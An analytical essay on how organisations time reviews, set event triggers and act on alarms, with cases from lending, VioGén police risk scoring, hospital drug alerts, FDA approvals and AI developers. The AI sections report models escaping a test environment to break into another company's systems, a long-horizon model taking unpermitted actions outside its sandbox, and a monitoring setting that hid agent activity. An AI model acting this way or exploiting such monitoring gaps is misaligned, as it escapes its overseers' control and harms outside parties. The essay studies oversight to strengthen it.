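Suppose the lender adds an event trigger that finds 70 per cent of stale approvals one month after they go stale. It keeps a yearly review as a backstop, which catches the other 30 per cent after six months on average.

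| Cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly backstop reviews | 1 × $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Reviews when the trigger is right | 0.7 × 0.2 × $15,000 | $2,100 |
| Harm before the trigger fires | 0.7 × 0.2 × $600,000 ÷ 12 | $7,000 |
| Harm from approvals the trigger misses | 0.3 × 0.2 × $600,000 ÷ 2 | $18,000 |
| Total without false alarms | | $42,100 |

This is $17,900 less than the best schedule without a trigger. But each false alarm leads to another $15,000 review, so about 1.2 false alarms a year would cancel the saving. The uncorrected weekly test described earlier would produce two or three a year.

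A cheaper first response would help a great deal. If an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a day or two for $1,000, the lender can tolerate almost 18 false alarms a year before six-monthly reviews become cheaper. This works only if the analyst doesn't also dismiss real alarms.

The trigger must also find enough stale approvals. If it finds 40 per cent instead of 70, the yearly cost before false alarms is $56,200, and one false alarm every four years cancels the saving. If it finds less than about 32 per cent, the trigger with its yearly backstop costs more than six-monthly reviews even without false alarms. A list of events could easily fall below that rate if the managers who make the changes also judge whether they are significant.

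### Without the backstop date

Dropping the yearly backstop review looks like an easy way to save money, because the trigger catches most problems and more than nine in ten backstop reviews find nothing. It would cut the lender's expected first-year cost from $42,100 to about $26,000.

The saving doesn't last, because each year there is about a 6 per cent chance that the approval will go stale without setting off the trigger, and no later review will find it. The chance that the lender is unknowingly running a stale model is about 26 per cent after five years and 45 per cent after ten. The expected yearly cost rises to roughly $60,000 in the second year and $266,000 in the tenth. This assumes that no later event exposes the problem, which is pessimistic but not absurd for an unreported use like the card team's.

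A manager who judges the change after a year will probably think it succeeded, because the trigger has worked as designed, spending is down, and by definition nobody has noticed the approvals it missed.

The trigger does justify less frequent scheduled reviews. They now have to find only 30 per cent of stale approvals, so the best interval between them lengthens from six months to about eleven. It would be about 19 months with a trigger that finds 90 per cent, and five years with one that finds 99 per cent. An organisation would need a nearly perfect trigger before it could reasonably drop scheduled reviews, and it could hardly know it had one without using those reviews to find what the trigger missed.

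### Event-based sampling

Control engineers, who design systems such as thermostats and autopilots, also choose between acting at fixed times and acting on events. They call these periodic and event-based sampling. In a standard simplified problem, event-based sampling performs three times as well as periodic sampling.

In a simple example, a room's temperature drifts up and down at random, and a controller can return it to the target instantly. Engineers usually measure the error as the squared distance from the target, so that large errors count for more. Here, the average squared distance grows by one unit an hour after each correction.

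If the controller corrects the temperature every hour, the average squared distance from the target rises steadily from 0 to 1 between corrections and returns to 0 at each one, so its average over time is 1/2. If the controller instead waits until the temperature is exactly one unit above or below the target, it still makes one correction an hour on average. But the squared distance never exceeds 1, and for random movement its average is 1/6. This cuts the average squared distance to a third with the same average number of corrections, because the controller acts only when the temperature has moved a full unit from the target.

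This result depends on a sensor that monitors the temperature continuously and never fails. For the event-based controller, no signal means that the temperature is within its limits, so if the sensor fails just after a correction, the controller does nothing. After twelve hours, the expected squared distance is 12, or 72 times its usual average. A broken sensor would also impair a controller that is due a reading every hour, but the missing reading would reveal the fault within an hour.

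The comparison also counts only corrections and leaves out the cost of monitoring. That may be fair for a thermostat, but a lender has to pay people to watch for new uses of a score, and those people may well be the card team itself.

The lender can get the same advantage as the hourly reading by asking for regular reports even when nothing has happened. For example, each department could confirm every month that it isn't using a score for anything new, and the monitoring program could send a message when it finds no change. A missing report would prompt a telephone call. Some managers would confirm without checking, but a false written statement would be harder for them to excuse than failing to report a new use.

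### Reviews that people can see coming

In the model so far, approvals become stale by accident. But someone who benefits from a stale approval can change their behaviour in response to the timing of reviews. Suppose the card team knows that a validator will list every user of the loan score on 15 January. The team can stop requesting scores in the first week of January and start again in February. If it does this every year, an annual review on that date will never find the unapproved use, even though it continues for eleven months of the year.

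Unannounced reviews make this harder, but some ways of randomizing their dates have serious drawbacks. The table again uses the mortgage model, with an average of two reviews a year.

| Timing | Average time before a review finds a stale approval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates six months apart | 3 months | $60,000 |
| A random day in each half-year | 3.5 months | $65,000 |
| Completely random days | 6 months | $90,000 |

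Completely random reviews do badly because they sometimes leave very long gaps, when an approval is more likely to go stale. Reviewing on a random day in each half-year costs only $5,000 more than reviewing on fixed dates when staff are honest, which is a reasonable price if the lender has any doubt about their honesty.

The half-yearly method still has a weakness, because after a February review staff know that another can't come before July. The lender could fill the gap with small spot checks, such as looking up which programs requested the score on a randomly chosen day. These checks take far less work than a full review, and the card team could be sure of passing them only by no longer using the score at all.

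### Embedded assessments of AI developers

AI developers could also prepare for a review they expect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from the think tank GovAI and other institutions, examines assessments in which independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. It compares four ways to time these assessments.

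| Timing | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when the developer agrees | Easy to arrange and useful for trying out a new kind of assessment | Long gaps, and the developer may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result |
| Periodic | Nobody has to decide whether a review is due, and evaluators can check whether the developer has fixed earlier faults | The date may not be when a review is most needed, and the developer has time to prepare |
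| Event-based | Scarce evaluators go where the risk has changed | Many events are visible only to the developer, and some occur after the harm |
| Unannounced | Evaluators are more likely to see ordinary conditions | Vetting, equipment and supervision are hard to arrange at short notice, and developers may refuse |

In March 2026, one staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally. The assessment was ad hoc, with only a tentative plan for a second. One finding was that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring ignored it. An engineer could introduce a fault like that during routine work, without any event that would trigger a review.

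An event prompted the second assessment, a careful investigation that began only after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they returned to clear up questions and gaps in earlier versions of their report. They could not query the model involved.

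The researchers suggest several earlier events that could trigger a review, including a large gain in capability, new tools or permissions for internal agents, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. The developer and the evaluators might still disagree about whether an event called for a review and how broad the review should be.

Unannounced inspections are standard in some other fields. The researchers cite international nuclear safeguards, food and drug factories, and British food hygiene. An AI developer may be harder to inspect at short notice than a restaurant kitchen, because it might have to pause or alter a large training run. The researchers also note that surprise adds little when what is being inspected is hard to manipulate beforehand.

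They recommend that evaluators have a continuous presence, rather than any of the four as the final arrangement, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Where that isn't yet feasible, developers should host periodic reviews with follow-up after specified events, but only as a bridge to continuous assessment. They favor continuous assessment mainly because developers frequently change their models, tools and monitoring, so a review's conclusions may not hold for long after the evaluators leave. Permanent evaluators would also avoid repeated set-up work and could check whether repairs last.

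The cost model supports this reasoning if systems change that fast. If approvals went out of date four times a year instead of once in five years, with the other figures unchanged, the best review interval would be about six weeks. If evaluators needed two of those weeks for vetting and learning the systems, they might as well stay between reviews. The researchers accept that continuous assessment would be hard to justify where systems change slowly, but they expect such cases to be uncommon.

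Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each plant, and the OCC keeps a continuous presence at banks with over $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so the researchers suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. Their recommendation seems sensible, but it rests on argument, two short assessments and comparisons with other industries. Neither assessment compared different kinds of timing.

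### VioGén

Spanish police use both fixed dates and event triggers in their VioGén system, which started in 2007. The system scores a woman's risk of further violence by a partner or former partner, and it covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

A police officer fills in a form about the woman, the man and the violence. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which the officer may raise but not lower. The level determines which protective measures the police must take and how soon they must assess her again. Higher levels have shorter intervals, consistent with the cost model. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues give the maximum intervals under the 2019 protocol. Spain's interior ministry changed some of them in its *Instrucción 1/2025*, which took effect on 30 June 2025.

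| Risk level | Maximum interval, 2019 protocol | Maximum interval, 2025 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciable | 90 days | Level abolished |
| Low | 60 days | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 days without |
| Medium | 30 days | 30 days |
| High | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extreme | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The 2019 protocol also required a reassessment after a new incident. According to *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, an outside audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, police used one version of the follow-up form when a scheduled reassessment came due without an incident and another after an incident.

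The 2025 protocol separates the two more sharply. Police use the follow-up form as time passes without a new offence, or when they learn something that may affect the risk. After a new complaint or a breach of a court order, they must complete the full initial assessment form again. A judge or prosecutor can also request a reassessment.

The ministry dropped the "not appreciable" level because some women in it went on to suffer attacks that could be serious. The change in name made the review deadline earlier for some women and later for others. A woman at low risk without court measures used to be reassessed within 60 days and may now wait 90. A woman with a court order who was at the lowest level under the old system is now reassessed within 60 days instead of 90.

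The first follow-up combines an event with a deadline. For women at medium risk or above, police reassess after the first court hearing that decides on a protection order, and no later than 15 days after the initial assessment. The court's decision is a good time to reassess because it may change what the man is allowed to do. The deadline is there in case the court is slow.

### Active and inactive cases

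Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) reports 104,770 active cases on 31 October 2025, of which 89,006 were at low risk, 14,753 at medium, 988 at high and 23 at extreme risk.

If those numbers stayed constant, the maximum intervals would require about 595,000 to 775,000 reassessments a year, depending on how many low-risk women had court measures in force. Low-risk cases would account for over 60 per cent of that work, and the 23 extreme cases for less than 1 per cent. This is why the low-risk interval matters so much to the police. Shortening it from 90 days to 60 for every low-risk case would add about 180,000 reassessments a year, whereas checking the extreme cases twice as often would add fewer than 3,000.

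Another 766,973 cases were inactive, meaning the police were not monitoring them. An inactive case has no date for reassessment. It becomes active again if the woman makes a new complaint against the same man, if he breaches a court order, or if another change, such as his release from prison, calls for protection. In the cost model's terms, these cases have event triggers but no backstop.

The police have good reasons to make many cases inactive. The man may have died, or years may have passed without trouble. Reassessing every inactive case yearly would roughly double the police's scheduled work, and many women might not want an officer to ask about an old relationship every year. But the police can also make a case inactive after failing to find the woman for three months, and her silence is weak evidence that she is safe.

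Under the 2025 protocol, before police make a riskier case inactive, they must supervise it for at least three months and then interview the woman if they can. This applies, for example, if the software has put the woman at medium risk or above in the previous three months, or if she made at least two further complaints in the six months after her first. On 31 October 2025, 6,291 cases were under supervision.

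### Events that nobody reports

Most event triggers in VioGén need somebody to tell the police what happened. In a national survey that Eticas cites, only 21.7 per cent of women who had suffered violence from a partner had reported it. In its own interviews, Eticas heard about obstacles including fear of the man, dependence on his money and worry about custody of children. These obstacles don't disappear after a first complaint, so the survey gives some reason to doubt that women will report every new incident, although it didn't measure repeat reporting.

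Even when a woman goes to the police, the trigger can fail because it depends on the officer at the front desk. One of the 31 women Eticas interviewed said that officers had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. She had to travel to another city to file it, and the system then rated her as high risk. Another waited twelve hours at a police station to avoid an officer who had called her a liar. Eticas found its interviewees through a network of survivors, so they may not be typical.

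An assessment made straight after an incident can also rely on poor information. Over 80 per cent of the women described problems with the form, and some had been too shocked to answer well. One had a panic attack during the questions and went to hospital. A scheduled follow-up lets an officer ask again on a calmer day. Under the 2025 protocol, officers can revise the initial assessment for up to 72 hours, partly to reduce the number of questions marked "not known".

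These gaps may particularly affect women born abroad. Martínez Garay and colleagues found them over-represented among inactive cases and at the lower risk levels. The ministry attributed this to their reporting new attacks less often after a first complaint, which it took to mean that they suffer fewer. The researchers suspect that some suffer just as many but don't return to the police. If so, a system that lowers a woman's risk level when she reports nothing would give less protection to those least able to report.

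To test this indirectly, the researchers looked at women killed by partners or former partners between 2015 and 2021. Relative to population, about five times as many foreign-born women as Spanish-born women were killed after making a complaint. That doesn't prove the suspicion, because foreign-born women were killed at about 3.6 times the rate of Spanish-born women overall, with or without a complaint. But it makes it hard to treat a lack of new complaints as proof that a woman is safe.

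### Killings and overdue reassessments

The ministry's figures don't include the number of late reassessments. Martínez Garay and colleagues report killings by risk level but not by time since the last assessment, so an outsider can't tell whether a woman was killed shortly after a review or when one was overdue.

Between 2007 and 2016, 94 of 602 women killed by a partner or former partner had made a complaint. The researchers give a risk level for 81 of the 94, and 64 of those (79 per cent) were at the two lowest levels, which had the longest review intervals under the later 2019 protocol. These figures do not make a strong case for reviewing low-risk women more often, because about 92 per cent of active cases were at those levels at the end of the period. Low-risk women therefore made up a smaller share of the deaths than of the cases. For 2013 to 2015, the researchers put the share of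 cases that ended in a killing at 0.01 per cent for the lowest level and 0.32 per cent for the highest level for which they give a figure.

Eticas counted 126 women killed after a complaint between 2009 and 2019, out of 475 killings in the area that VioGén covers. Eticas worked from court records because the ministry had refused its requests for the underlying data. The count does not distinguish between failures of the schedule, failures to respond to an incident, and cases in which the police did everything on time and could not have foreseen the attack.

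It is also unclear how much a scheduled reassessment adds. Eticas reports that officers left the software's risk level unchanged 95 per cent of the time, but this figure comes from a 2014 source that predates both protocols. If officers accept the score almost automatically, a reassessment is only as good as the new answers they enter. The figure doesn't show that reassessments are pointless, because new answers can still change the score.

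*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), a wider study led by Martínez Garay, finds that VioGén is good at identifying low risk, because the vast majority of women at that level suffer no later attack. It is weaker at identifying high risk, because many women at that level aren't attacked again either. Police protection may have prevented some of those attacks, since high-risk women are protected more closely. This also makes it hard to compare review intervals, because women at high risk get both more frequent reviews and more police attention.

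False alarms matter here too, and the harm they do depends on the action they trigger. VioGén also flags "special relevance" cases, in which the software detects a raised risk of very serious or lethal violence. About 11,000 cases had this flag at any time in 2024. Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that it would identify at best 13 of the roughly 16 women a year who are killed after making a complaint. They consider the flag an acceptable reason for closer police protection, but not for pretrial detention, which would mean jailing some 846 men for each killing it might prevent.

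The study recommends that the ministry publish anonymised data, as Catalonia does for a similar system in its prisons. For each killing after a complaint, researchers would need the dates of the last assessment and the next one due, and any incident the police learned of in between. A cluster of deaths after missed dates would suggest that the police need more staff or better enforcement of the schedule, while deaths after an incident that led to no reassessment would suggest a faulty event trigger.

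The 2025 protocol may also have created a useful comparison. Some low-risk women without court measures now wait up to 90 days for a reassessment instead of 60, while similar women with court measures still wait up to 60. Researchers with access to the records could examine whether new attacks rose more in the group with the longer wait. They would have to account for other changes that began on the same day, including the new risk levels. They would probably also have to measure all new attacks, because killings are too rare to show a difference.

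## What happens after a trigger fires

A VioGén reassessment on the due date helps a woman only if the police change her protection when the new answers warrant it. Likewise, the lender's October alert about short credit histories is useful only if the lender then makes a decision about the model.

### From the alarm to the decision

At the lender, a complete response would have five steps.

1. The head of validation confirms within two working days that she has seen the alert. If she doesn't, the program sends it to her deputy, and two days later to the chief risk officer.
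2. The interim state that the committee chose in advance takes effect.
3. The validation team investigates and reports within thirty days of the alert.
4. The committee renews, narrows or withdraws the approval, using a standard of proof that it also set in advance.
5. The committee's secretary records the alert, the evidence, the decision, the reasons and who made it.

Srivastava expresses part of this chain as a product, d × t × c, where *d* is the chance that the organisation detects a failure, *t* the chance that it then intervenes in time, and *c* the chance that a timely intervention contains the failure. At the most favourable values in his invented example (90, 80 and 80 per cent), the organisation contains about 58 per cent of failures. Perfect detection would raise that only to 64 per cent. An organisation with good monitoring may therefore gain more from making sure that somebody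 responds to alerts than from improving detection.

The standard of proof matters most when the investigation is inconclusive. If the approval stands until someone proves a fault, a hurried investigation makes the model more likely to keep its approval. Under Srivastava's framework, R-BED, a claim with too little evidence either way is "unresolved", which does not count as safe. R-BED does not allow a system that could do severe or irreversible harm to run without restrictions while a claim about that harm is unresolved.

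The committee also has options besides keeping or scrapping the model. Mukundan and colleagues list narrowing the permitted use, seeking more evidence, withdrawing the claim, and reconsidering the decisions that relied on it.

A record is useful even when the committee dismisses an alert. If the committee has dismissed the same alert in October, December and March, an auditor can see this in the record and ask why. Srivastava would require every exception to have a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date.

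### Who bears the risk of delay

Suppose the lender's model scores 1,000 applications a month and would refuse 400 of them, 40 of those wrongly. Staff take half an hour to decide each application by hand.

| Interim state | Effect of each month of review | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 40 people get a wrongful refusal | The applicants |
| Restrict: staff decide every case the model would refuse | 200 hours of staff time | The lender |
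| Suspend: staff decide every case | 500 hours of staff time, and everyone waits longer | The lender and all applicants |

The choice also affects how long the review takes. If the model continues as before, the head of personal loans loses nothing when the review runs late and may well ask for another round of analysis. She has a reason to want the review finished if the 200 hours come out of her budget every month.

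A restriction has to match the suspected fault. Sending refusals to staff does nothing for people like the delivery driver, whose loan the model wrongly approved. Srivastava similarly argues that piloting a system on, say, 5 per cent of cases limits how many people a fault can affect but doesn't protect those affected. For serious harms, he would accept a restriction only if it includes a tested safeguard that blocks the suspected route to harm.

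An interim restriction needs less proof than a permanent withdrawal. If a faulty mortgage model does $50,000 of harm a month and a restriction that prevents all of it costs $10,000, the restriction is worth imposing once the chance of a fault exceeds 20 per cent. If the committee waits until a fault is more likely than not, applicants bear a risk that the lender could remove for $10,000.

### Doctors who override computer alerts

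Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, and doctors can usually override the warning. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled 16 studies of alerts about interactions between drugs and found that the average override rate was still about 90 per cent.

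Many of these overrides are sensible. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors overrode just over half. Reviewers judged about 53 per cent of a sample of the overrides appropriate, but the figure ranged from 92 per cent for allergy alerts to 12 per cent for alerts about kidney function.

Wrongly overriding an alert can do harm. In intensive care, Adrian Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential injuries from drugs followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The overrides may not have caused the whole difference, since the riskiest patients may also be the hardest to prescribe for.

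Sending fewer alerts appears to help. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. This is the practical harm of the false alarms that frequent testing produces.

Ranking alerts by severity may help too. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same list of drug interactions. The first sorted its alerts by severity, and the second displayed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of alerts at the first centre and 10 per cent at the second. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100 and 34 per cent, but the software at the first centre did not let doctors proceed without dropping one of the drugs.

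Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert of this kind in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. The alert made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians dropped the order in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 13.5 per cent under usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

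The lender's head of validation is less likely to stop reading alerts than a hospital doctor, because she may see four a year while the doctor may see dozens in a day. But acting on one of her alerts costs far more than changing a prescription. The trial suggests that people respond more often when ignoring an alert takes effort, and that some of those responses will be mistakes.

### Drugs approved on a condition

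Since 1992, the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug benefits patients. The company sells the drug while the trial runs, so the interim state is "continue".

The inspector general of the US health department reported in September 2022 that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals, 104 of which still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and almost twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were late.

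Some delays have an innocent explanation. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo, so approval makes the required trial harder to complete. But while the trial is late, the company also keeps its sales and avoids the risk of a bad result.

A finished trial may not decide whether an approval stands either. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Companies or the agency had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. The FDA can accept other evidence, such as a longer time before the cancer grows, so the outcome depends partly on its standard of proof.

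Withdrawal could also take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while patients still have a reason to enrol. The FDA must now set the trial's conditions, such as a target completion date, by the time of approval, and companies must report progress every six months. A company that fails to pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law. Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

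The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made it final in February 2024. This took under eight months, compared with thirty for Makena. It was a fairly easy case, because the company had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021. Trials take years, so it is too early to judge whether the law has reduced their delays.

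### OpenAI's suspended deployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended an AI model that could work on a difficult problem for hours or days without help. During limited internal use, the model took actions that its users had not permitted, including some outside its restricted environment. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access.

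OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. Older safeguards had checked the model's actions one at a time, which can miss a series of harmless-looking steps that leads to a forbidden result. OpenAI added a monitor that tracks the whole series and can pause the session. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

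Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to reach other employees' computing resources. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

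The pause shows that a company can stop a system, repair it and test the repair. It is weak evidence on whether companies will carry out consequences set in advance, because OpenAI doesn't mention an earlier rule that required it to stop, and no outside customer depended on the model. OpenAI also doesn't say who made the decision, how long the pause lasted or what standard the model had to meet to return.

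When the new monitor pauses a session, the user examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This also leaves the decision to the person with the most to gain from continuing, since the user wants the task finished, much as a doctor wants to complete a prescription. OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often. Counting how often users resumed, and how often they were right to, would show whether they are starting to override the monitor by habit.

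A threshold set in advance played a larger part in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company later restored a narrower and more secure way to run code, and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to better-protected environments, with safety research among the first in line. The burden of delay therefore fell on the teams that wanted to restart.

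### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. Many people understood it as a promise to stop training and releasing more capable models if the safeguards weren't ready. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise.

Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the most demanding requirements alone.

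Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk, for example, gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in his own name. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause and badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. The severe consequence had made the people judging the trigger less willing to say it had fired.

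The old policy did work at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it activated the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which it could do at reasonable cost. But the policy's change log shows that in the same month Anthropic stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

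Critics differ over how much the 2026 change matters. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund object that it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting public risk reports like Anthropic's new ones, and they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. A report in which a company admits high risk but defends release anyway won't alarm people the way a pause would have, because a pause is a costly signal that the danger is serious.

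On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and partly because an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. The original clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

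The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable, and that it had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

Anthropic will still delay in two cases. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it falls short of them. Both depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it admits it will often know too little.

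In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It said no particular safety problem had prompted the postponement. The company will reassess in January and extend the delay if its progress is unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The pause therefore has a review date, but Anthropic decides what counts as progress.

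In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a general halt to AI development but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. As a review trigger, the promise specifies what Anthropic would do but not how it would detect the condition for doing it.

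Anthropic's record suggests that an organisation is more likely to keep to a consequence set in advance if it can tolerate the effects. The company installed the safeguards it could manage, but removed its commitment to pause before it had to act on it. One company's history can't establish a general rule, and the escape clause makes this a poor test of a binding promise. But a lender that threatens to switch off a model it can't do without should expect whoever reads the alert to face the same pressure to avoid the consequence.

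### Authority to suspend

One remedy is to let someone outside the team that runs the system suspend it. For systems that could do severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava would have someone other than the business owner or the head of evaluation approve use. At the lender, the chief risk officer could restrict the model without the consent of the head of personal loans, who could appeal while the restriction stayed in place.

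The chief risk officer has the authority to stop the model, but to use it in practice he needs access to the switch, a fallback service, and pay that doesn't depend on the number of loans. Without these, he has good reasons never to stop it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other AI systems already pose. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. These are useful checks, but in ordinary cases the person who runs the business also helps decide whether to hold back the company's product. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval for any model above a set level of capability.

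R-BED also sets default responses in advance. If a serious harm occurs, the system stops until a review. If an important safeguard fails a test, the matter goes to a higher authority, and the system stops if that safeguard was the only barrier. If there are more alerts than the reviewers can handle, the problem would also go to a higher authority, because unread alerts don't protect anyone.

### Testing with planted faults

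A lack of alarms can mean either that there is nothing to report or that the monitoring program is broken, so the lender should test the program with made-up data for a month in which 40 per cent of applicants have short credit histories. The test should cover everything that follows the alarm, including whether the head of validation responds and whether refusals actually go to staff. The lender should run it on a copy of the system so that no real applicant gets a false decision.

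Srivastava would test human reviewers in a similar way, by planting known errors in their normal workload. The organisation counts the errors they catch and the wrong recommendations they approve. It also counts the correct recommendations they reject, because a reviewer who blocked everything would catch every planted error. Very quick decisions with almost total approval suggest that reviewers aren't reading the cases properly. Reviewers who cannot block or reverse an action fail the test regardless of the counts.

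A few successful drills prove little. If the lender runs one a month for a year and all twelve succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would take 29 drills without a failure to show that the rate is below 10 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent. These figures assume the drills are independent and resemble real alarms. Staff who know the date of a drill will do better than usual.

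Srivastava first released R-BED in late October 2026, and nobody has tested whether it works. He lists seven hypotheses that could turn out to be false, including that independent testers find failures a team's own checks miss, and that his rules block poorly supported decisions without blocking many good ones. Outside testing has some practical support from a single assessment, in which METR's evaluator found a way around Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks.

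### When stopping does harm

The strongest objection to automatic suspension is that people may depend on the service. The four patients in Philadelphia waited for drugs they needed because software had made a generally sensible rule too hard to override. If a false alarm shuts down a benefits agency's payment system on a Friday night, thousands of people may be unable to pay their rent, and those with no savings will suffer first.

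As with a lapsed approval, the agency can stop only part of the system, in this case the actions that could hurt people. The system could keep paying everyone their last approved amount while staff handle every cut and refusal. Some recipients would get too much for a few weeks, which would cost the agency money but leave nobody without food. A hospital could let a doctor override a hard stop after calling a pharmacist who answers immediately, and have a colleague review the override the next day.

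This doesn't work for every system. If the software is sending payments to the wrong accounts, for example, continuing them may be worse than stopping. Some services also can't run safely in a partial state. The organisation then needs a fallback that staff have practised, and a person on duty who can reverse an automatic stop within the hour and must record why.

A suspension can also last too long. A benefits agency that stops payments during a review saves money every week the review is late, so it has little reason to hurry. If it must keep paying until it decides, it bears the cost of the delay.
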